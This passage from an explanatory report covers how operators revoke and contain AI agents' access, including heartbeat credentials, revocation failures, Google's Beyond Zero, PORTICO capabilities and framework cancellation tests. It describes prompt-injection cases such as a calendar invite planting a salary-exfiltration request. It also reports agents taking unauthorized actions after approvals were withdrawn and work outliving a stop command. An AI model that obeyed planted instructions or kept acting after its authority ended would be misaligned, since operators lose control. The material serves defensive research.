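Here *W*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum age the data store accepts (30 seconds), Δ*h* is the interval (10 seconds) and ε is the difference between the parent's clock and the data store's. With accurate clocks the limit is 40 seconds, or 800 reads at the support agent's speed. Under this scheme, the operator who halted the support agent's main process at 10:00 would also have cut off its sub-agent by 10:00:40.

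Deochake tested the scheme with worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and with settings that put the limit at 20 seconds. After the parent was killed, five workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. When Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on, all ten of its attempts failed because the check took place outside the model. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

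Deochake calculates a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing 40 seconds with the full life of a one-hour token. Against a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The better argument for heartbeats is that they work when the data store has no connection to the issuer.

Heartbeats also have drawbacks. If the data store's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the delay can reach 70 seconds. The data store cannot distinguish a lost heartbeat from a revocation, so an unreliable network will shut out legitimate agents. In Deochake's simulation, data stores refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. A thief who obtains the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until every data store is sent a message cancelling the key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware to make theft unlikely.

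Deochake proposes adding the heartbeat data to ordinary OAuth tokens that last, for example, 24 hours. A data store that checked only the signature and expiry time would presumably accept such a token all day, so data stores would need to check the heartbeat data too. The scheme is still a research design with open-source code and has not become a standard.

### Revocation in the Model Context Protocol

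Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool server that checks its callers must validate the token on every request. But a server that verifies only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

The tool server uses a separate token for the data store behind it, so the two may take different amounts of time to start refusing requests after access is revoked. Reads that pass through both stop as soon as either refuses. But a thief who has the tool server's own token can bypass the tool server, and only the data store's refusal will stop them.

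Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes how an administrator can revoke access in Agent Builder, a product that offers tools to outside AI applications through the protocol. Revoking a connection cuts off one user's session, but the user can reconnect by approving access again. Revoking the client cuts off all its users, who can't reconnect until they have another client. Elastic says the effect is immediate but adds that existing tokens stop working "at the next validation", so the real delay depends on how often validation happens. Removing an employee from the company's identity provider does not revoke that employee's connections, so a departed employee's agent may stay connected if an administrator forgets to revoke them by hand.

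Liu and colleagues found that the June 2025 version of the protocol's base specification did not fully specify how a revocation is carried through to enforcement. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes replacing bearer tokens, which anyone can copy, with keys that stay in hardware, for use with both the protocol and OAuth. Such keys would have stopped the Drift attackers, who stole tokens and used them on their own machines. They would not by themselves stop a misbehaving agent that can still use its key.

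### When a delivered revocation is not enforced

An operator who gets a success code for a revocation will probably assume it is complete. Liu and colleagues tested whether that assumption is safe. They divide a revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5, and built a system in which a fault could interrupt the revocation between the fourth and fifth stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the part of the system with the fault |
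|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed message | Yes |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | Yes |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | Yes |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse and has sent a receipt | No |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | No |

The system ran on 16 machines at Amazon Web Services. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent "session revoked" notices to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways. The gateways controlled access to a file service and a PostgreSQL database. Liu and colleagues then added a firewall rule that blocked only the messages from one receiver to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach that receiver, and agents' calls could still reach the gateways.

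In each trial, the researchers revoked a session and sent 225 calls through the eight gateways. Any call a gateway allowed would create a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these directly instead of relying on the gateways' own reports. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 225 calls. With the fault, the receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls they received, and all 112 took effect. After the researchers removed the firewall rule, the gateways again refused all 225. The researchers ran 30 trials, rebuilt the system on new machines and ran 30 more, with identical counts.

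Liu and colleagues fixed the 49.78% proportion in advance by assigning 112 of the 225 calls to the gateways they were going to isolate, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail. The trials show that every record up to C3 can look normal while half the gateways still accept the old permission. Those records are identical in the healthy and faulty cases, so analysing them more closely would not reveal the fault.

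The experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, another older OpenAI model, ten tasks involving files and databases, ran each task twice under each condition and revoked the agent's session after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across all the runs, and the gateways refused every one. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, resulting in 145 changes to files or databases. The agent completed very few of its tasks in any condition, so the test shows what an agent attempts after a revocation but is weak evidence about competent work.

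The effects the researchers counted were all writes. A read leaves no new file or row, so an operator who wanted the same assurance about the support agent would have to check the data stores' access logs.

Sending the notice by a second route may not repair a failure of this kind. Keycloak can deliver notices by push or poll, but once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and does not offer it again for polling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting a repair from a missing gateway receipt. They also suggest pausing an agent's high-impact calls until the receipts arrive, or checking each one with the issuer.

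Short lifetimes are a useful safeguard here because they work without a revocation message. If the four isolated gateways had held permissions that lasted five minutes, they would have stopped accepting calls when those expired, despite the fault, but the operator would still have had no receipt to prove it. When Liu and colleagues modelled credentials that simply expired after 60 seconds, the design failed their test for evidence that an auditor could check.

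## Checking every read: Google's Beyond Zero design

Revocation begins only after somebody notices a problem and decides to act. A valid token doesn't speed up either step, because it shows what an agent may do in general, not whether a particular read makes sense. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that judges each action as it happens and can withdraw access without waiting for a person. Valente and Zalewski both worked in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, when they published the design in May 2026.

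### From the application to the single action

Beyond Zero extends BeyondCorp, a security model Google introduced in 2014. BeyondCorp checked a user's identity and device to decide whether to let them into an application, rather than trusting anyone on the company's network. An employee who was let in could often reach far more inside the application than their job required, and an agent that inherits an employee's permissions can reach all of it much faster.

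In Valente and Zalewski's design, the system makes a separate access decision for each action on a resource, such as opening a document or exporting a table. The same rules apply whether the request comes through a web page, a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol. The support agent's company could require an open support case for every customer record the agent reads. On the morning the agent's queries stopped matching open cases, the system would have refused the first read without one.

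The design has two layers of control. Fixed rules form the "floor", which applies to every request. An AI-driven layer, the "ceiling", looks at behavior and adds obstacles when an action is unusual or risky, even if the request satisfies every fixed rule. Valente and Zalewski keep the fixed rules because a system that relied entirely on AI judgments would be hard to verify.

### The four components

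In the first component, autonomous governance, AI reads personnel records, project records and documents, and turns them into attributes used in later decisions, such as an employee's role, a document's sensitivity, or the customers someone is currently working for. It does this in advance because a language model would take too long to work out the attributes during each read. But stored attributes can go out of date. If an employee leaves a project at 10:00 and the system updates the attribute at midnight, their agent can keep reading the project's files for fourteen hours.

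Event intake tracks what people and agents do by collecting access logs from servers, signals from employees' devices, and agents' prompts, plans and tool calls. A fast cache holds the processed data needed for immediate decisions, while a larger store keeps the fuller history.

The reasoning engine uses all this to return one of three verdicts: allow, deny or challenge. Its fast mode compares attributes and can block an action before it happens. Its slow mode looks for patterns across many actions, such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski expect such investigations to take minutes instead of hours or days. The support agent reads 6,000 records in five minutes, so the slow mode could limit a theft but would often be too late to prevent it. The engine also uses its verdicts in later decisions, so suspicious behavior in one application can affect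 access to another.

The last component handles challenges and containments. A challenge gathers more information before the system decides whether to allow an action. The person may have to explain why they need a file, touch a physical security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval for a bulk export. A containment lasts longer and revokes some or all of the actor's access. In one of Valente and Zalewski's scenarios, an attacker buys a contractor's stolen credentials and tries to open documents unrelated to the contractor's work. The credentials are genuine, but the attacker must get approval from the documents' owner.

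### SalesGenie

Valente and Zalewski follow one request through the system. SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports, tries to query a strategic planning document in Google Drive. Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid certificates and may read sales reports.

Under Beyond Zero, the reasoning engine first checks the person, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. Their risk score has risen because they recently tried to open other data unrelated to their work. The engine then checks the document, which has the highest confidentiality rating and which usually only the strategy and finance teams open. A fixed rule requires a matching work assignment for data with that rating, and this person has none.

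The system issues two challenges. The person must confirm that they intended the agent's request, and must then ask the team that owns the document for approval. Meanwhile, the system runs a slower investigation of the person's recent activity, which may find attempts to take data out of the company. When the person fails the challenges and the investigation finishes, the system contains the person.

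The two challenges address different threats. If a planted instruction had hijacked SalesGenie, an honest employee could catch it at the first challenge by saying they never asked for the document. A dishonest employee would confirm the request, so only the second challenge would stop them. The example ends with the person contained, but an operator who suspected the agent would also have to stop SalesGenie from working for everyone else. Neither step would recover the sales reports SalesGenie had already read.

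A person can lift some containments by passing a challenge. Only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the person and their manager. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to impose the vast majority of containments automatically and send only a tiny percentage to human reviewers. A mistaken containment could therefore begin in seconds and last until the security team has time for an interview.

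### Where the enforcement point sits

Checking every action works only if no action can bypass the check. In a September 2026 survey of authorization architectures, Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put an enforcement point. They find that an enforcement point near the model has more information about the task, while one near the data is harder to bypass. The table groups their placements into three categories and adds how quickly each responds to a revocation.

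| Placement | What it can see | What bypasses it | When a revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | The user's request, the plan, earlier results and the proposed call | A stolen credential used elsewhere, or a sub-agent that calls a tool directly | At the next call, if the program is intact and checks current permissions |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The tool, the arguments and the agent's credential, but often not the task | Any direct route to the data store | Once every copy of the gateway has the change |
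| At the data store | The credential, the record and the operation, but often not the user or task | Copies held outside the store | At the next read if the store checks current permissions, otherwise when the token expires |

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and send the email.

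A guard beside the model can detect the outside address and block the email. It can't determine that the idea of sending it came from the invitation unless it receives provenance, a record of which source each piece of data came from. If a sub-agent calls the email tool directly, the call bypasses the guard. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, but without information about the task, it has to either refuse all outside email or allow this message. A guard in the program that coordinates the agents could detect the problem if it had the provenance record, but only a check at the email service can guarantee that a call bypassing that program is refused.

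No check inside Drift could have stopped attackers who used its tokens elsewhere, and a gateway would have helped only if Salesforce had refused requests that bypassed it. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers, and the data store seems the most important one for containment. It may have little information about the agent's task, but it can enforce a simple instruction to refuse all of that agent's requests.

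Google already sells a gateway of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, Agent Gateway applies access policies to the traffic that passes through it and, by default, blocks any connection that those policies don't allow. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes an optional feature that adds a judgment similar to Beyond Zero's AI-driven ceiling. A language model checks each tool call proposed by the agent's model against the user's request and against rules that the company has written in plain English. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes it from the model's response before the agent can act on it.

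Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent that reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. But the judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it generates them, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells customers to turn streaming off and use a supported model provider. The feature was still in preview in November 2026.

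Google also plans to block one way of bypassing such checks. GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に* (2026) reports that from February 2027, AI agents will have to reach Gmail and Drive through a dedicated entry point, and a person will have to confirm before an agent sends email or changes who can see a file. Thota and Calder (2026), in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, announced the general release of the tool servers for this entry point and of Agent Gateway. The confirmations will limit what an agent can do with the data, but an agent with permission to read a mailbox could still read all of it without confirmation.

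### Can a language model keep track of permissions?

Any enforcement point needs an accurate record of who may do what. An agent that already keeps a memory of its work could in principle keep this record too. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can maintain such a record while people grant and revoke permissions.

A list of who currently has access doesn't show who will lose it when a company revokes a permission. Suppose the company lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes that permission to Agent 2. If the company then revokes Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 loses access too, unless the company had also given Agent 2 the permission directly. The list would look the same in both cases, because both agents can export data before the revocation.

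The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Take a chain of *N* agents in which the company authorizes the first and each agent authorizes the next. The company or any agent may also authorize an agent further down the chain, which adds a shortcut. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who has access today. Each one may be present or absent, so at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

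different sets of grants give identical current permissions but can lead to different results after a revocation. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion sets. A database needs only 45 bits to record which shortcuts exist, but a summary that leaves them out can't recover them.

The test consists of pairs of cases like the two above. Both cases in a pair end with the same revocation and question, but the correct answer is "allow" for one and "deny" for the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

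Choi and colleagues first gave four models with downloadable weights an extract of up to 256 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) from each history. Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 got none of the 16 pairs right, and Mistral Small 4 got two. When the researchers added a correct decision from a trusted source, the first three got all 16 right and Mistral Small 4 got 15. With a dummy decision that contained no information about the permissions, all four got none right. Because the trusted source had supplied the answer, these results mainly show that the models used a correct decision when they had one.

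OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it could read the full history and none when it had only the extract. The extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so even a better model could only have guessed. GPT-5.6's full-history score shows that it could reason about revocation when it had the necessary facts.

In a harder test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 had to keep the record themselves. They received the history in eight batches of eight events and updated a memory limited to 1,024 tokens after each batch. They then answered from that memory. For comparison, the researchers also gave them the full history or an exact permission record.

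| What the model had | Qwen3.6, pairs correct out of 96 | Gemma 4, pairs correct out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact permission record | 94 | 88 |

The exact record always fitted within the same limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the lower scores. The prompts described the exact record as complete but the models' own memory as possibly incomplete, which may explain part of the gap. But some of the memories were wrong. Gemma sometimes kept a permission but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. In the cases about expiring permissions, Gemma's memories passed the researchers' checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but it still answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

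Choi and colleagues also ran Qwen on 128 cases twice, once with a permission check that was only advisory and once with a gate that checked each action against a trusted record before carrying it out. In each run, Qwen attempted eight actions that it had no permission to take. All eight took effect with the advisory check, and none did with the gate. The gate didn't improve Qwen's judgment, which scored zero pairs in both runs.

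The cases were synthetic and followed a few fixed patterns, so the scores don't predict how often a deployed agent would make such errors. The scores are still a good reason to keep permissions in an ordinary database and have the enforcement point check them there. If the agent then proposes an action based on a mistaken memory, the mistake doesn't give it access.

### How strong is the case for Beyond Zero?

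Beyond Zero addresses the overly broad permissions that made the Drift and Klue breaches so damaging. A rule requiring a manager's approval for bulk exports would probably have stopped the theft of Cloudflare's support cases, even before anyone noticed the attackers. But Cloudflare's records were in Salesforce, which would have had to apply the rule itself or get a decision from Cloudflare's system. Valente and Zalewski acknowledge this dependence and want business applications to let their customers' own policy systems make access decisions.

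There is little evidence that the design works. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's July announcement, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that early internal prototypes and deployments show better detection of access abuse, but they give no figures and promise data in later papers. Valente and Zalewski give no error rates. They write that Google needs to authorize tens of millions of machine actions per second, but the system they describe handles thousands of decisions per second, and they don't explain the difference.

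InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who supports the goals but calls the paper "aspirational" because Google hasn't built all the components. Valente, who has since left Google, wrote more confidently on LinkedIn that Google had long been well ahead of others in authorizing every action. Both could be right if Google already runs the fast checks but is still working on the AI investigations.

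InfoQ reports that critics on the forum Hacker News objected to basing access control on AI at all, because an AI system may decide the same case differently at different times. Pogorelec notes a Google engineer's similar warning that the verdicts of the gateway's judge "may vary". The objection is weaker against a design in which AI can only add restrictions to fixed rules, since an unpredictable refusal is usually less harmful than an unpredictable approval. Surapani and colleagues defend the same division of roles and hold that risk scores must not replace rules that allow no exceptions.

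However, Beyond Zero's two layers aren't fully separate, because AI also prepares the attributes that the fixed rules use. If AI labels a strategic plan as an ordinary sales document, the rule for highly confidential data won't apply to the plan. Valente and Zalewski also suggest that a mature system could skip the security-key check for people it considers low-risk, which would let AI remove checks as well as add them.

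False alarms and missed attacks could both do harm. If the AI layer wrongly challenged one in 10,000 of the support agent's 72,000 reads an hour, people would have to handle about seven false alarms an hour from that agent alone, or 7,200 an hour from a thousand such agents. People who get that many requests are likely to start approving them without looking. Misses are harder to estimate because they may not be independent of each other: an attacker who finds one request that the AI layer fails to challenge can repeat it thousands of times.

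Before relying on such a system, a company could measure its false alarms by running it without enforcement, as Google's engineer recommends for the gateway's judge. To measure how often the system misses unwanted reads, the company would have to stage attacks, because ordinary logs don't show which allowed reads were unwanted.

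## Permissions that end with the task: capabilities for coding agents

A coding agent may need to edit a particular file for two minutes of an hour-long task. Usually it can edit that file for the whole hour, so an attacker could exploit the permission by planting an instruction that the agent reads after it has finished editing. A company can reduce this risk by granting each permission for one step and withdrawing it when the step ends, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Capabilities suit this approach because the company can grant them individually and, with some extra mechanisms, withdraw them individually too.

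### Names, permissions and forwarding objects

Under an access-control list, a program can name any resource, and the system decides whether to open it. A program that relies on capabilities can't refer to a resource until someone gives it a capability for it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes `cp` two names. `cp` has to be able to open any file the user might name, so it runs with access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open connections. Unix gives `cat` the user's full access too, but it needs only the two connections to copy the file.

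Most agents work like the first command. The model outputs a file name as text, and the tool opens the file with the user's permissions, even if the name came from a planted instruction.

Capabilities are hard to take back, however. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, explained that a holder can copy a capability and pass the copies on. If the owner issues a weaker capability, the holder can keep using the old one. The owner could search every program's memory for copies, which is impractical, or give the resource a new identity, which cuts off everyone.

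Redell described another option that was already common, a "caretaker" placed between the holder and the resource. In Miller and Shapiro's version, the owner creates two objects, a caretaker and a revoker, that share a variable pointing to the resource. The caretaker forwards each request to whatever the variable points to, and the revoker empties the variable. The owner gives away the caretaker and keeps the revoker. Every copy of the capability leads to the same caretaker, so emptying the variable disables them all. Redell objected that the extra step slows every access, and designed a system with revocation built into the capabilities.

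Suppose the support agent's company gave it a caretaker for the contract store, and the agent passed a copy to its sub-agent. The operator could cut off both with one action, without knowing that the sub-agent existed. If the company had also given the sub-agent its own caretaker, that caretaker would keep working. In the ResidualAuth test, language models had to work out this kind of difference from a history of grants, but with caretakers it follows from how the objects are connected.

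Caretakers can make an investigation harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of every program with permission to use a compromised resource. The list would include the caretaker but not the programs that reach the resource through it. An operator would therefore also need a record of which programs received each caretaker.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed it for web services. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that a request must meet, such as "read only" or "before 3 p.m.". The service that issues the token has a secret key *K* and calculates a signature from it with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Each new caveat produces a new signature:

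$$sig_0 = HMAC(K, id), \qquad sig_i = HMAC(sig_{i-1}, caveat_i)$$

Here *id* is the token's identifier. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one, then passes on the caveats and only the newest signature. The recipient can add more caveats but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier signature, and HMAC can't be reversed to recover it. The service recalculates the whole chain from *K* and checks every caveat against the request.

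The support agent could use this to give its sub-agent a five-minute, read-only token for one customer's contracts without contacting the contract store. But the agent would still have its own, broader token. Adding a caveat restricts only the new copy, so someone has to add the caveat before the token reaches a program they don't trust.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, and Birgisson and colleagues suggest using a service that checks for revocation. If each proof lasted 30 seconds, a revoked agent could read for at most another 30 seconds. The main technical drawback is that only the service that holds *K* can verify the token. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard and that the most widely used software library for them is "not widely liked".

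### How PORTICO closes permissions

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies revocable capabilities to coding agents. "Lingering authority" is a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the step that justified it has ended, such as permission to edit a file, change a repository's history or contact an outside server. The paper's system, PORTICO, is an enforcement point between the model and its tools. Each task has a written contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden and which events end each temporary permission.

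In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a file called api.py and carry the change through to serialization.py. At first it can use only api.py, its test file and the test command. PORTICO blocks its attempt to read some packaging notes because the contract doesn't allow it. When the agent requests serialization.py, PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues a handle, an opaque reference tied to that grant of access. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options shown to the model. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file with the name alone, and PORTICO rejects the old handle.

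The model can't decide when a permission ends. PORTICO accepts only events from outside the model, such as the result of a test it launched, a signal from the program that manages the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that a step is complete, PORTICO logs the statement as untrusted text. Reopening a closed permission requires a new outside event.

### What the PORTICO tests found

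Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model. In ten runs, the agent completed the task under both versions and then tried to reread a file it should no longer have had permission to read. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them. In six further cases, the model was told to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter a repository or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, which succeeded under the version without revocation.

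These results show that the mechanism works, but their size is not very informative because the comparison system had no way to refuse. Santos-Grueiro also set up the reuse attempts, so these attempts don't show how often agents misuse leftover permissions on their own.

PORTICO's temporary grants let agents do most of the work that their narrow initial permissions had prevented. Across 185 runs of bounded coding tasks, agents with only their initial permissions succeeded 21% of the time. When they could request more through PORTICO, they succeeded in 161 runs (87%) and never went outside the contract. With a fixed list of permissions that stayed open throughout, they completed 180 runs (97%) but went outside the contract in about 8% of all runs.

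The results on real software projects were mixed. In one set of 14 tasks, every system tested, including one with full access, completed all 14 without a violation, so there were no violations for PORTICO to prevent. In a broader set, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup with PORTICO, compared with all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts closed a permission too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some agents never asked for a new one.

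Hiding withdrawn permissions from the model may not reduce its attempts to use them. In one group of tasks, agents made 67 forbidden requests with PORTICO's short menu, which hides those permissions, and 84 with the full menu. In another group, they made 48 with the short menu and 39 with the full one. The enforcement point refused all of these requests.

### Checking again when an action becomes permanent

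An approved call can still take effect after its permission ends, as with the trading agent's queued order. PORTICO's tests avoided this problem by handling requests one at a time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes to solve it with commit-time authorization, in which the service that carries out an action checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the action permanent.

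At that moment, at least one complete justification must be valid. It must include a live approval for that exact action, and the facts behind the approval must still hold. Any steps that had to come first must be finished, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that the action belongs to. For an action *x* and a set *C* of possible justifications, the rule is

$$allowed(x, C) \Leftrightarrow \exists J \in C : valid(x, J)$$

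The rule requires a single justification *J* to pass every test. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live and approval 4 names the current version, so a system that checked separately for a live approval and for one naming the current version could allow a change that nobody currently approves.

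Agent products have already needed such checks. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and repaired flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as when someone rewrote a script after a person had approved running it. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

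### An export whose approval is withdrawn

Santos-Grueiro's tests covered tickets, browser forms and code releases, but the same reasoning applies to a database export. Suppose that at 14:00 a manager approves the support agent's export of version 7 of a refunds table to an outside auditor. At 14:01 the agent prepares the query, and at 14:02 the export service confirms the approval and queues the job. At 14:05 the manager learns that the auditor's contract has ended and withdraws the approval, but the job still runs at 14:06.

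| What the export service relies on | What it finds | Result at 14:06 |
|---|---|---|
| The approval the agent saw at 14:01 | Approval was live | The export goes out |
| Its own check at 14:02 | Approval was live | The export goes out |
| The table's version at 14:06 | Still version 7 | The export goes out |
| The approval, checked as part of sending the file | Approval withdrawn | The service refuses |

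Checking the table's version fails because the manager changed only the approval, not the table. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the approval and the ticket data belonged to separate services, and someone withdrew the approval after the last ordinary check. A version check and two kinds of approval recheck each allowed the unauthorized change in all 15 runs.

The export service can't lock another service's record while sending the file. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action that expires after a set time. If the approval service issues a 30-second reservation and the manager withdraws the approval 10 seconds later, the export can still go out during the remaining 20 seconds. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but is more likely to expire before a slow job can use it.

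A careful company would run the check both when the database releases the rows and when the file leaves. If the job copied the rows at 14:03 and the service checks only when sending the file, it can keep the file from the auditor, but the rows are already in the job's temporary storage. The check on sending would also catch an export that is still queued after the agent that started it has ended.

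### Do agents notice that an approval has gone?

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make changes only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Something then changed during the work. The table shows how often three of the models completed a task through an unauthorized action when nothing in the service blocked it. It covers 36 runs per model and condition.

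| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |

In many of the runs without a signal, the agents had no way to discover the change, so the high numbers in those runs aren't evidence that they ignored the rule. The status tool is a better test. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Notices clearly help, but an approval can still end after an agent last checks it, so the service has to check the approval itself.

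An agent can continue its task after a service refuses one of its actions. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to publish software after someone had silently withdrawn the approval. A service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 releases, each of which passed its software tests, while a service that also checked the approval published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions allowed.

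### What the tools must support

Both of Santos-Grueiro's systems depend on complete mediation. PORTICO also needs a catalogue that translates each tool call into a resource and an effect. Commands on a command line are difficult to translate because one command can do many things, so PORTICO refuses those it can't classify or asks for approval to run them. PORTICO also allows too much if the contract does. Santos-Grueiro did not test PORTICO with databases or business applications, or measure how long people take to write the contracts.

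A company could add a caretaker to a tool server without changing the database behind it, but someone who stole the tool server's own credential could still bypass the caretaker. Duplicate agents also complicate revocation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, note that an offline copy may come back online and present a permission inherited from a revoked predecessor.

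Strict checks can also block harmless work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two approved changes to the same ticket together. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, so the service refused the second. When 16 programs tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

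After PORTICO closes a file, the file's contents may remain in the model's context, and a commit-time check doesn't cover information already disclosed. Narrow permissions can still limit the loss if the company sets them before the first read. If the support agent can open only the records of the customer whose case it is handling, an attacker who takes it over gets one customer's data before the permission ends, instead of 1,200 records a minute.

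## Work that continues after an agent is stopped

An operator who wants to stop an agent quickly will probably use the "cancel" command in its framework, the software library that passes calls between the model and its tools. The developer may also have set a timeout, which ends a run or a tool call that takes too long. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks in July and found that none could guarantee that all work had stopped once the framework reported that the run had ended.

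The six were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan also found that in the five that can pause for a person's approval, an action could still take effect during the pause.

### A test without a model

Khan used a script in place of the model, so every run of a test made the same tool calls. The tool performed a harmless action on the test machine and logged it. While the tool was working, the script cancelled the run or let a deadline pass. Khan then compared the log with what the calling program had received. The framework failed the test if the tool acted after the program had received a cancellation or timeout error.

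Leaving out the model made the results repeatable, and Khan got the same verdicts in at least three computing environments. Because no model was involved, the results also can't be explained by a model ignoring an instruction to stop.

### Why a tool can outlive its run

Python tools can be asynchronous or synchronous. An asynchronous tool returns control to the framework whenever it has to wait, such as for a database reply. The framework can deliver a cancellation then, and the tool ends. A synchronous tool keeps control until it finishes. Because this could hold up every other task in the program, frameworks often run the tool in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. Python has no safe way to stop such a thread from outside. When the operator cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running.

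Suppose the support agent calls a synchronous tool at 9:59:50 that takes 30 seconds to copy 600 records to a file. The operator cancels the run at 10:00:00 and immediately sees that it has ended. But the tool's thread keeps running, reads the remaining 400 records, and finishes the file at 10:00:20. The file remains even if the framework discards the tool's reply and the model never sees those records. Khan's tests counted actions rather than reads, but a thread can finish either after the run is cancelled.

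Asynchronous tools in JavaScript have this problem too, because the language cannot interrupt a promise, an object that represents a result that will arrive later. LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, but the tool still acted afterward.

Khan found similar behavior in Temporal, an engine for running long business processes that developers often recommend as a more reliable base for agents. A blocking task finished its action after the caller had received the cancellation error. The same task stopped in time when it regularly reported its progress, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports. Temporal's documentation does describe cancellation as cooperative, meaning the task has to take part in it.

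### Which frameworks stop or refuse the work

In the table, "late action" means that the tool acted after the caller had received the error.

| Framework | Cancel, tool in a worker thread | Cancel, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No result | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
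| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action | Stopped | Stops asynchronous tools; rejects timeouts on synchronous ones |
| CrewAI | Late action | No result | Error arrives only after the tool has acted |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late action | Late action |

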